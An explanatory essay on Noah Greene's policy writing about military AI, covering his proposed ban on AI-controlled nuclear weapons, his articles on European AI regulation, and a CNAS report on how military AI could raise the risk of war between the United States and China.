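# Noah Greene on military AI and stability between the United States and China

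## Who Noah Greene is and what he has written

Noah Greene is a policy researcher who worked on military AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that studies defense and national security. Military AI means AI systems that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting sensor data to guiding weapons. Two works that carry his name deal with the danger that such systems could bring nuclear powers closer to war. In the article *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), Greene proposes a ban on AI-controlled nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) is a CNAS report that two of his colleagues wrote with his help. He also wrote about AI policy in Europe. His known work consists of seven items from March 2023 to April 2024, which he produced as a junior member of staff.

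According to *Noah Greene*, his CNAS staff profile, Greene has a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Alabama and a master's in public policy and administration from Northwestern University. At Northwestern he specialized in global policy, worked as a teaching assistant, and researched foreign policy decisions, international negotiations, regional security, European affairs and international institutions. The profile lists no technical degree, and his articles fit that background. He writes about treaties, regulation and the interests of states, and only in passing about how an AI system works or why it fails.

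He joined the CNAS project on AI safety and stability as its project assistant, the title listed in Lawfare's *Noah Greene*, and was its research assistant by February 2024. Part of his job was working with four of the center's programs and its director of studies to keep the project running smoothly. CNAS now lists him as a former research assistant but doesn't say when he left. The latest dated record of him in the post is a press interview from May 2024.

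His stated research agenda widened over time. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described it as the military applications of AI in the United States, Russia and China. CNAS later added Europe and the role of international institutions in emerging technology. Tech Policy Press' *Noah Greene* replaces military applications with "AI policy", which fairly describes what he was publishing by then.

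### CNAS and its AI project

When CNAS launched the project on August 17, 2022, it explained why a defense think tank would study AI accidents (CNAS, 2022). Countries are putting AI into their armed forces and intelligence services while the technology still has serious weaknesses, and a system may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Military rivals also react to one another, so one country's decision to field a system can leave every side less secure. The two problems combine in a crisis, when a drone that strays across a border because of a software fault may look to the other side like the start of an attack. A government that fears falling behind also has a reason to field a system before its engineers have finished testing it.

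CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability* describes five parts of the work that followed. Staff studied how governments might control the computing power behind advanced AI, how to prevent catastrophic failures (both accidents and unauthorized use), and how the Pentagon should test AI before relying on it. They also studied how China and Russia make decisions about military AI. The center saw a gap in American understanding of how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), might use the technology. It worried about Russia's military because it had shown it was willing to field automation that performed poorly. The July 2023 report came out of the work on China.

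CNAS hoped to reduce these risks through better testing, shared norms and confidence-building measures. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, a hotline or a shared rule, that lowers the chance of a misreading leading to war. Because it does not limit anyone's arsenal, rivals can sometimes agree on one even when they cannot agree on arms control.

The center's AI work included this idea before Greene arrived. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project he joined, had earlier recommended a grant of $101,187 for a CNAS working group that was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for measures of this kind for military AI. A later grant, listed by Good Ventures, provided $8,324,325 over three years for work on AI policy and governance in general. Both grants fell under the funder's program on potential risks from advanced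 AI, which probably helps explain why accidents and escalation were so prominent in the project.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* appears to describe the same project under a new name, with much more emphasis than before on rapid gains in AI capability and on competition with China.

### The publications

In order of date, Greene's known publications are these:

- March 1, 2023: *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, in Lawfare. Greene wrote it alone. He starts from an American pledge to keep a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions, meaning an arrangement in which a system cannot take a given action until a person has approved it.
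- July 25, 2023: *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan "with Noah Greene." Its subject is strategic risk, the authors' term for a raised risk of armed conflict or of nuclear war between the two countries. They preferred it to the more usual "strategic stability," which has many competing definitions, some of them confined to the nuclear balance.
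- July 26, 2023: CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a digest of the center's writing on AI, which Greene compiled with Anna Pederson.
- Undated, probably the second half of 2023: "Make Room | Study Session: AI Governance and National Security," a podcast with Ainikki Riikonen.
- Undated, probably between July 2023 and February 2024: "The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe," by Greene alone.
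- February 28, 2024: *UK Versus EU* (2024), in Tech Policy Press, by Greene alone.
- April 2, 2024: *Will France Be the AI Hub of Continental Europe?* (2024), in the same outlet, also by Greene alone.

The dates for the two undated items rest on their place in the list that CNAS keeps, which runs from newest to oldest.

No known article by Greene covers Russian AI in the Ukraine war, PLA doctrine, or REAIM, the international summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, though his research agenda might lead a reader to expect more on Russia and China. Samuel Bendett wrote the CNAS studies of Russian military AI, *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (2023) and a longer report on Russia (April 2024).

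Greene is easier to confuse with Michael Depp, a colleague on the same project. Five weeks after Greene's article, Lawfare published Depp's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), about the Political Declaration, the non-binding American statement of 2023 on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Both men quote the same sentence from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review about keeping a human in the loop. But Greene asks for a binding ban on one class of weapon, while Depp defends broad voluntary norms as quicker to adapt and more likely to restrain states in the meantime.

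### The articles on Europe

"The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe" most likely appeared in Encompass Europe, a magazine on European affairs. CNAS lists the magazine among the outlets that have published Greene, and the magazine has a contributor page for him.

The title is puzzling because the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to purely military systems. According to Finabel (2026), a body that works on cooperation between European armies, Article 2(3) excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that the treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The Act still covers dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, also says EU law covers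 defense AI only in part, through dual-use systems.

If the Act does slow military innovation, then, it must do so mainly through companies whose products also have civilian uses. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues similarly that an exemption for defense doesn't fully shield it when the underlying technology is the same, and that civilian rules which shape the market will also shape what armies can buy. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, discusses the reverse case, in which military systems later find civilian uses.

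In *UK Versus EU*, Greene prefers Britain's approach to regulating AI. The British government planned to regulate sector by sector, relying on existing law where it could. The EU sorted AI systems by risk across the whole economy, banned some uses such as social scoring, and required monitoring of the riskier systems it allowed. Greene thinks the EU's AI Act is too broad, calling it a "gut punch" to software that in some cases did not exist yet. He argues that most AI risks had not appeared in a way that called for hard rules across sectors. He grants that the British approach depends on regulators who may understand AI only superficially, and on a new central risk unit that might not be able to give them enough support.

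His complaint about breadth soon found support in Brussels. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* recounts that the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness warned that dense regulation could deter investment, and that the European Commission later responded to mounting criticism of the Act by proposing to simplify it. Greene's argument from flexibility is weaker, because companies cannot plan around a policy that a government can change at will. He counts it in Britain's favor that the Conservatives could largely choose their own path "as long as they’re in power," but they lost power a little over four months later.

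This article is in some tension with the one on nuclear weapons. In 2023 Greene wanted states to ban weapons that, by his own account, nobody was known to have built, but in 2024 he faults the EU for sacrificing innovation to a hypothetical future. The two positions are consistent if governments should act earlier when the possible harm is greater. He comes close to saying so when he singles out nuclear weapons for their "civilization-destroying nature," but he does not develop this principle or say how it would apply to other uses of AI.

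The article on France is more of a market survey. Greene thinks President Emmanuel Macron's plan to make the country the AI center of continental Europe could succeed if France loosens its labor code, trains and recruits more engineers, and raises far more capital. He writes that the €385 million raised by the French company Mistral AI was a tiny fraction of what was needed, and cites a French commission's recommendation to invest €5 billion a year for five years. He doubts that leading Europe would make France a global center, a position he expected the United States, China and Britain to hold.

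The money was committed sooner than the article suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that Macron's pitch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 was backed by a €109 billion commitment, more than four times the commission's total, although a commitment is not yet spending. Greene's doubt about France's global rank held up better, since the same reporter left the summit struck by Europe's "also-ran status."

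Greene discusses military matters only at the end of the France article, where he observes that success could add to the country's military strength as AI tools enter defense systems. He went a little further in an interview with the German broadcaster DW. Louis (2024), in *France Is Reaching for the Stars in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that only the leaders in AI will "control the keys to the castle" and decide how autocracies use the technology. On that view, Europe's weakness in AI is a security problem as well as an economic one.

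### Who wrote the report on China

The July 2023 report is the longest and most detailed work with Greene's name on it, so it matters how much of it is his. On a think tank report, "with" usually marks a contributor who ranks below the authors and did research or drafted some passages. CNAS has not credited Greene consistently. In its press release, CNAS (2023) credited "authors Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, with Noah Greene" and then listed all three under "Authors." A footnote in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a later CNAS report in the same series with Stokes as first author, omits the "with" and names the three as equals.

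The better evidence suggests that Stokes and Sullivan were the lead authors. The digest that Greene himself helped to compile, published the day after the report, still lists him after "with." Stokes also treated the report as a lead author would when he testified in February 2024 on the PLA's use of AI before a commission that advises the US Congress. In his written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) refers to "my CNAS report," says that he partly adapted the testimony from it, and again cites it as "with Noah Greene." He also reuses, almost word for word, a passage from the report that the press release had quoted, about AI bringing mostly narrow changes at first and perhaps revolutionary ones later.

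None of this shows which pages Greene worked on. Stokes credits colleagues in the AI Safety and Stability project with technical insights that informed his testimony. Greene belonged to that project, but Stokes names nobody. It is safest to credit the report's argument to Stokes and Sullivan and to treat Greene as a contributor who may not have agreed with every recommendation. The Lawfare article is the best source for Greene's own view of AI and nuclear war.

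## The proposal to ban AI-controlled nuclear weapons

Greene starts from a pledge in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Greene calls this a valuable first step that other nuclear powers should follow, but he doesn't trust it to last. He thinks the US military sees no need for AI-controlled nuclear weapons partly because no rival seems to be building them, and that Washington could drop the promise if one did.

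He thinks states have agreed on nothing firmer because they fear losing out. A state that signs a ban gives up any advantage it might gain by fielding such a system first, and bars itself from matching an enemy that later fields one. According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), the main nuclear powers widely acknowledge the risks, but fear of lagging behind might still push them to adopt AI of unproven reliability. Greene also points to the UN's expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced only 11 non-binding principles. He infers that governments regard the whole subject as a problem for later.

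Greene proposes a treaty banning research and development of semiautonomous and fully autonomous AI-enabled nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) would lead the talks among nuclear-armed states. The United States, Russia and China would begin, and a summit with France and the United Kingdom would follow once the three had established some basic desire for a deal. Greene says little about how to bring in the other four nuclear-armed states (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), although one of them causes much of the trouble in his scenario.

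### The cases behind the ban

Greene places AI's possible roles in nuclear weapons along a spectrum. In the most extreme case, a system identifies targets and fires on them without human approval. In the next most extreme, a person locks a target into the system, which can then fire independently. He knew of no existing example of either. Besides the risk of catastrophe in war, he thinks both would increase the chance of accidentally releasing a nuclear weapon, which he calls a "broken arrow".

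The nearest historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "dead hand," which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership in Moscow. As Greene describes it, a person first had to activate the system. A network of sensors then determined whether the country had been attacked. If it had, the system tried to reach the top leaders for confirmation, and if nobody replied, a designated official decided whether to launch. People therefore activated the system and made the final decision, but a machine judged whether an attack had taken place. The official would presumably have had little to go on except that judgment and the leaders' failure to reply.

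Greene mentions the Petrov case only in passing, as a lesson in keeping humans in control. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right, since the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. But Petrov corrected a faulty warning and had no authority to launch anything, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the warning system.

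Greene sets his own scenario in 2050. Russia and China have modernized their arsenals, which now include some semiautonomous and autonomous missile systems, and the Pentagon abandons its pledge to keep up with them. North Korea, led by Kim Jong Un's sister Kim Yo Jong, fears an assassination that would leave the government without a leader, so it fields hypersonic nuclear missiles that can launch without human approval if sensors detect the seismic shock of an attack. A malfunction in any of these countries' systems could then start a nuclear exchange that nobody ordered.

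The North Korean part is more plausible than the date suggests. In September 2022, six months before Greene's article, North Korea adopted a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders to launch, but the motive is the one Greene describes.

### What counts as semiautonomous

Greene never defines "semiautonomous," and his examples are inconsistent. He uses the word for Perimeter, where by his own account an official made the final decision. In his example of the locked target, a person chooses what to hit and the machine decides when to fire. A treaty that banned systems like Perimeter would ban some that have a human in the loop, but a treaty limited to machines that fire by themselves would leave Perimeter legal. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons uses "semiautonomous"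 for any weapon that, once activated, is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Read literally, that could cover the nuclear missiles the United States already has.

The term "AI-enabled" causes a similar problem. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reserve "AI" in this context for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow preprogrammed rules. By that definition, Perimeter almost certainly did not use AI. A missile that launches whenever a seismometer reading passes some threshold would not use it either, so Greene's ban might not cover the most alarming weapon in his scenario. It would be better to leave AI out of the definition and prohibit any nuclear weapon that can launch without a person ordering it at the time. Greene comes close to this when he writes of weapons "in which a human operator is not fully in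 control."

The wording of the ban matters because states have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Lamberth and Scharre, who both worked at CNAS, examine when arms control has succeeded, which makes their article the most useful test of Greene's proposal. They conclude that states must want arms control, which usually means that the weapon has little military value compared with the horror or instability it causes. Arms control must also be feasible, which depends on clear terms, on whether states can comply and check that others do, and on how many countries have to join.

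### Whether anyone could check

Greene cites as precedents the 1963 test ban treaty, negotiated by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that governments accepted limits in both cases because they feared the consequences of unrestrained weapons work, and that the same reasoning applies to AI. This is a fair account of their motives, but the test ban also worked because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were harder to detect, largely because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes.

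Software research gives off no such signal. Lamberth and Scharre use limits on AI in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back, as their example of a restriction where an adversary probably could not observe compliance. Inspectors might examine the code, but the state could update it after they left. Continuous monitoring or fixing the permitted functions in hardware could help. But with monitoring, a routine update just before a conflict could trigger an alert that other states mistook for cheating. Inspections can also expose weaknesses to a rival, which is especially unattractive when the software controls a country's nuclear deterrent.

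Banning research would be even harder. Lamberth and Scharre note that when European powers tried to control new weapons in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, they restricted what armies could build or how they could use it, but not the underlying science. Engineers who automate a conventional missile learn much of what they would need to automate a nuclear one. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret program in breach of it. Greene's proposal would be more practical if it banned deploying autonomous nuclear weapons but not researching them. Compliance would still be difficult to verify, but inspectors would not have to monitor laboratories.

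Greene also expects the objection that relations between the major powers are too poor for a treaty, and he answers it well. The United States and the Soviet Union reached significant nuclear agreements despite deep distrust and episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis. The test ban came less than a year after that crisis. Lamberth and Scharre's history also supports him, since it shows that states have banned several weapons before anyone depended on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. Such bans can be easier because no military has to give up something it relies on for defense. As far as anyone knows, no military yet relies on nuclear weapons that launch themselves.

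The reply does not resolve the problem of verification. Under some Cold War treaties, the superpowers needed little trust because each could check on the other with its own intelligence. Where a missile's payload was hard to verify, negotiators sometimes limited a whole class of missile instead. That would not work here, because an autonomous missile may look exactly like an ordinary one. Greene does not say how the parties to his treaty would check on each other.

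Greene may also expect too much from making an agreement legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that fear of a rival responding in kind matters more. States broke a binding treaty when they used poison gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs without a formal agreement. If this is right, matching pledges from Moscow and Beijing would give Washington much of what it could get from a treaty, though a treaty would help settle exactly what each side had promised.

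### Dangers outside the ban

Greene's ban would still allow a president to order a launch based on an AI system's false report of an attack, because a human would remain in the loop. Yet his stated aim is to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. The 2022 pledge is broader in this respect because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of events.

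*Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 CNAS report by Stokes and three co-authors (Greene was not one of them), sorts the risks into three categories. The first is nuclear command, control and communications. The second is the structure of the nuclear balance, which might shift if, say, AI made missile submarines easier to find. The third is entanglement, in which AI-enabled conventional forces become mixed up with nuclear risks, as could happen if a drone attack disabled a radar that also gave warning of nuclear missiles. The report argues that the danger depends on the role of humans, on whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and on whether AI favors attack or defense. Greene's ban covers the role of humans at the moment of launch and almost none of the other issues. The report does not make such a ban one of its main recommendations. It calls for criteria to decide exactly how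 and when to keep humans in the loop across all nuclear-related processes, a less dramatic proposal that covers more of the problem.

Greene would have lost allies if he had extended his ban to early-warning systems. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in these systems could help to prevent escalation if governments understood the risks better. Chris McGuire, speaking in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) profoundly wrong, and thinks those systems must use AI throughout. He distinguishes this from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which a US national security commission recommended restricting in 2021.

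Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) suggested a more useful distinction. They worried more about AI that supports rapid decisions nobody can validate than about AI whose output people can check without time pressure. By this standard, using AI to assess an incoming attack in real time is more worrying than using it to schedule maintenance, whether or not a person gives the final order. The participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in nuclear command.

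Peter W. Singer, a widely read author on military technology, thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he responds to research such as a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer doubts that any government would put a model in that position, because there is no training data from nuclear wars and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. He also argues that leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate than elected ones. Armed forces also have little need for AI here, since nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance.

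Singer's own list of dangers includes an arms race that leaves each side feeling less secure, misjudgment caused by deception, faulty systems or overconfident humans, and weapons that give leaders less time to think. Hypersonic missiles that maneuver around sensors could cut decision time from roughly 15–30 minutes to under ten. He would therefore prioritize regulating such missiles over what he regards as symbolic measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

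Singer is probably right about priorities, at least for the United States and China. Hypersonic missiles exist, and a treaty could define and count them far more easily than software. His claim that leaders will never delegate is weaker, because the Soviet leadership was authoritarian and still arranged, through Perimeter, for others to launch if it could not. A ruler who expects to be dead when the decision comes has a reason to delegate that other leaders lack, and North Korea's leadership has this fear in Greene's scenario. The ban would therefore matter most for insecure governments with small arsenals, so Greene's focus on the P5 seems misplaced. Still, if the great powers have no use for these weapons, they should lose little by promising not to build them.

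### What governments have done since

Congress has given the American pledge some backing in law. Singer notes that Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. This makes the pledge somewhat harder to abandon quietly, but a later Congress could change the law, and it doesn't bind other countries.

The closest thing to the opening talks Greene proposed came on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was a real step because China had joined the United States in stating the principle. But the statement was non-binding, and Russia, the third government Greene wanted in the talks, took no part. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not research, development or the AI that might inform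 that decision, and it provides no means of checking compliance. One participant in the ChinaTalk discussion would not call it an agreement, only evidence that the two countries share the same intent.

A year later, on December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons."

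The resolution is broader than Greene's proposed ban because it applies to command systems as a whole, but it is also much weaker, since it is not binding and does not prohibit research or development. The larger difficulty for Greene is that no member of the P5, the group he wanted to lead, voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

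Not all of their objections were to the principle itself. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Greene recommended roughly the same order, although Russia may simply have wanted to delay.

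The American record that autumn also supports his distrust of political commitments. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning that it could lead to a "global governance regime."

Greene complained in 2023 about the slow progress of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, countries at those talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) confirms that the eventual regulations could be optional. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had sought negotiations on a stronger rulebook, but activists accused Russia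 and the United States of blocking firmer language. The forum works by consensus, so any single country can stop an agreement.

Even a strong text from Geneva might not do what Greene wants. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so they naturally focus on drones and other conventional arms, and it is unclear whether a future accord would address nuclear launch systems. Pressure for rules on those systems still comes mainly from countries without nuclear weapons. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the 75 states that have ratified the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons called for keeping the weapons under human control, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend.

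## How military AI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China

Greene's article is about machines that might launch nuclear weapons. The July 2023 CNAS report deals mostly with more ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting sensor data, flying drones and running communications. It lists five "pathways", or causal links through which military AI could raise strategic risk. The details of how these pathways work come from Stokes's February 2024 testimony, and Sullivan and Greene may not agree with them.

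### What China wants from military AI

China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Chinese planners divide this modernization into three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, and informatization means linking them through networks. Intelligentization means building AI and other emerging technologies into the whole force. In 2020 Beijing told the PLA to speed up work on all three at the same time by 2027.

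Stokes explains how the PLA hopes to use intelligentization to gain an edge over the United States. American forces are powerful because they share information, but this also makes them depend on one another. For example, a ship may be firing at a target that only a satellite can see. China could stop the ship from fighting without sinking it, by cutting its link to the satellite or its supplies. The PLA calls its version of this idea "multidomain precision warfare." The PLA needs AI for this because finding such weak points during a battle means processing more information than people can handle in time.

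Beijing also claims an advantage from military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. Stokes warned that the scope of the policy was unclear in practice, but later evidence suggests that it has had some effect. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's summary, China's established defense companies still lead, but newer suppliers and research institutions matter too. The study counted 1,560 organizations that won at least one award and 764 contracts that went to "nontraditional vendors," according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. These figures don't measure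 whether the PLA got anything useful from the contracts.

### What outsiders can see

The PLA reveals little about the AI it has fielded, so researchers mostly study what its officers, engineers and purchasing offices write. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and staff of defense companies and institutes wrote another 16. They were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But they may not have known about secret programs, and criticizing the PLA in print can damage a career.

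Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work. They selected the relevant documents with keywords and a language model, then reviewed a large subset by hand. The requests are unusually specific about what the PLA wants, but they don't show whether a supplier delivered it or whether it worked. Other researchers would also struggle to check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually.

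*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, is the most recent of the large reviews. It covers more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals and state media. The team had only the abstracts of some articles.

This evidence helps show whether the PLA is acquiring the capability, which is the first step in each pathway. It is much less useful for judging the later steps, in which the capability makes a war more likely.

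### The military balance

Stokes thinks the most likely source of risk, and the hardest to measure, is the combined effect of AI's improvements to China's military. AI can make maintenance, logistics, training and staff work more efficient, which gives the PLA more military power for the same spending. It also gradually improves some combat systems. If these gains tip the military balance toward China, the risk of conflict could rise, presumably because Beijing would be more willing to use force if it expected to win.

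Stokes expected the PLA to adopt AI fairly early in logistics and maintenance, where military tasks resemble commercial ones. That prediction has held up. Wang and colleagues found reports from army, navy and air force units that were already using AI to manage their warehouses. They suggest that foreign planners may need to revise their estimates of how quickly China can move supplies for a war. This matters because PLA logistics researchers regard slow supply as a critical bottleneck for large, rapid strikes.

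This pathway is weak because almost any improvement in the PLA would fit it. Stokes concedes that nobody could attribute a shift in the balance to AI alone. The pathway also covers only a Chinese edge. Stokes, Sullivan and Greene explain in a footnote that they don't examine the American approach in depth because of their intended American and allied readers and their own areas of expertise. Chinese writers see the same danger in American gains. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, who warn that a "hegemonic country" with many autonomous weapons would be less reluctant to intervene abroad. If both sides are right, each country's effort to stay ahead makes the other more afraid.

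### Decisions and information

AI could also lead to worse decisions in a crisis. Stokes suggests it might leave leaders less time to decide, give them bad information, or encourage an enemy to disrupt their deliberations with large information campaigns.

A leader who gets an assessment from AI in one minute instead of thirty has more time to think about it. AI shortens the time for decisions only if the enemy can also use it to act faster, or if leaders believe the enemy can and hurry to act first.

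The worry about bad information has better support. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would collect news and social media from around the world, predict how political events will develop, and help commanders plan a response. They think the United States may have to reconsider how it sends signals to China. Washington moves aircraft carriers and words statements carefully to influence Chinese officials. If those officials rely on software to interpret these signals, Washington also has to guess what the software will output.

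The PLA is also interested in deceiving others. One request described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and put new faces on people in videos. Another was for tools to detect such fakes, so the PLA evidently expects to face this kind of deception too.

According to Wang and colleagues, PLA writers know that AI may mislead their own side through false outputs, fake signals planted by an enemy, and "information cocoons," in which commanders overlook whatever the system does not show them. But the PLA also has reason to want AI's help for officers it describes with the phrase "five incapables," who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) found in *How Chinese Military Decisions About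 Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* that PLA writers also expect war to demand more of human commanders. An officer who cannot judge a situation without the software is also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Uncrewed systems

Stokes says drones and other uncrewed systems could cause escalation in several ways. A government might deliberately send a drone somewhere it would not risk a pilot. It might use one in a way it considers routine but the other side finds provocative. Or the drone might malfunction.

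The deliberate case doesn't depend much on AI, because a remotely piloted drone also has nobody on board. Governments may even be more cautious with a machine that makes its own choices. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, judges that American leaders would probably limit their use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. AI matters more in the other two cases, because it could make a drone's behavior harder to predict, and after an incident both governments might be unsure whether anyone had ordered it.

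In early 2024 Stokes wrote that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. Testing has advanced since then. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 program on Chinese state television in which one operator could control more than 200 drones that flew in formation and divided up tasks. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But a televised test is partly propaganda, and a request doesn't show that the system exists. Wang and colleagues regard swarms as still under active development rather than mature. Stokes's statement may still be true of the weapons in service, but it is a poor guide to what the PLA is trying to build.

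### Surveillance

AI is well suited to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance because it is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Stokes notes that it could also enable new kinds of spying where states have few agreed rules, and gives surveillance balloons as an example. One government may consider an operation ordinary spying while another treats it as a violation of its territory.

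The danger is greatest when surveillance targets nuclear weapons, a risk Stokes also discusses in his testimony. Countries hide missiles on mobile launchers and submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack. If AI could combine data from many sensors to track these missiles, a country might fear losing them in a first strike. That country could respond by building more missiles or planning to fire them earlier in a crisis.

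Stokes calls these uses theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. Fear of them can cause harm before then. He reports that Chinese experts worry about the United States gaining this ability, and he thinks their concern could be one of several reasons China is expanding its nuclear arsenal.

The PLA is trying to improve its underwater sensing. Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI that recognizes targets from sonar data, along with projects to map ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which all affect how sound travels. One request was for a "global" system that would use satellite measurements of the sea's surface. Probasco and colleagues connect this work with American submarines that could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. This work doesn't show that China can find the submarines that carry American nuclear missiles, which have far more ocean to hide in. Some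 of the Chinese specialists Bresnick studied thought existing underwater sensors were not good enough.

Better surveillance could also make war less likely. A government that can see that its rival is not preparing to attack has less reason to panic. Stokes does not discuss this benefit in his testimony, which is a serious omission because the same satellite image could either calm a crisis or help someone aim a missile. Whether surveillance makes war more or less likely depends largely on whether the weapons it reveals could survive an attack.

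### Command and communications

The last pathway concerns command, control and communications, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. Stokes expected the PLA to use AI here at three levels of sophistication. The simplest is to attack the enemy's systems, mainly through cyber operations, where AI is already fairly mature. A more demanding use is to run the PLA's own battles by coordinating drones, allocating scarce artillery shells and helping to write plans. Chinese military experts call one version of this a "command brain." The most ambitious use would be in strategic or political decisions, but Stokes expected China to hesitate over that for some time because the technology was immature and China's leaders insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons.

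The risk comes from one side improving both its own command and its attacks on the other side's command. Stokes says this could create "use or lose" pressure, in which commanders feel they must use a weapon before an enemy destroys or disables it.

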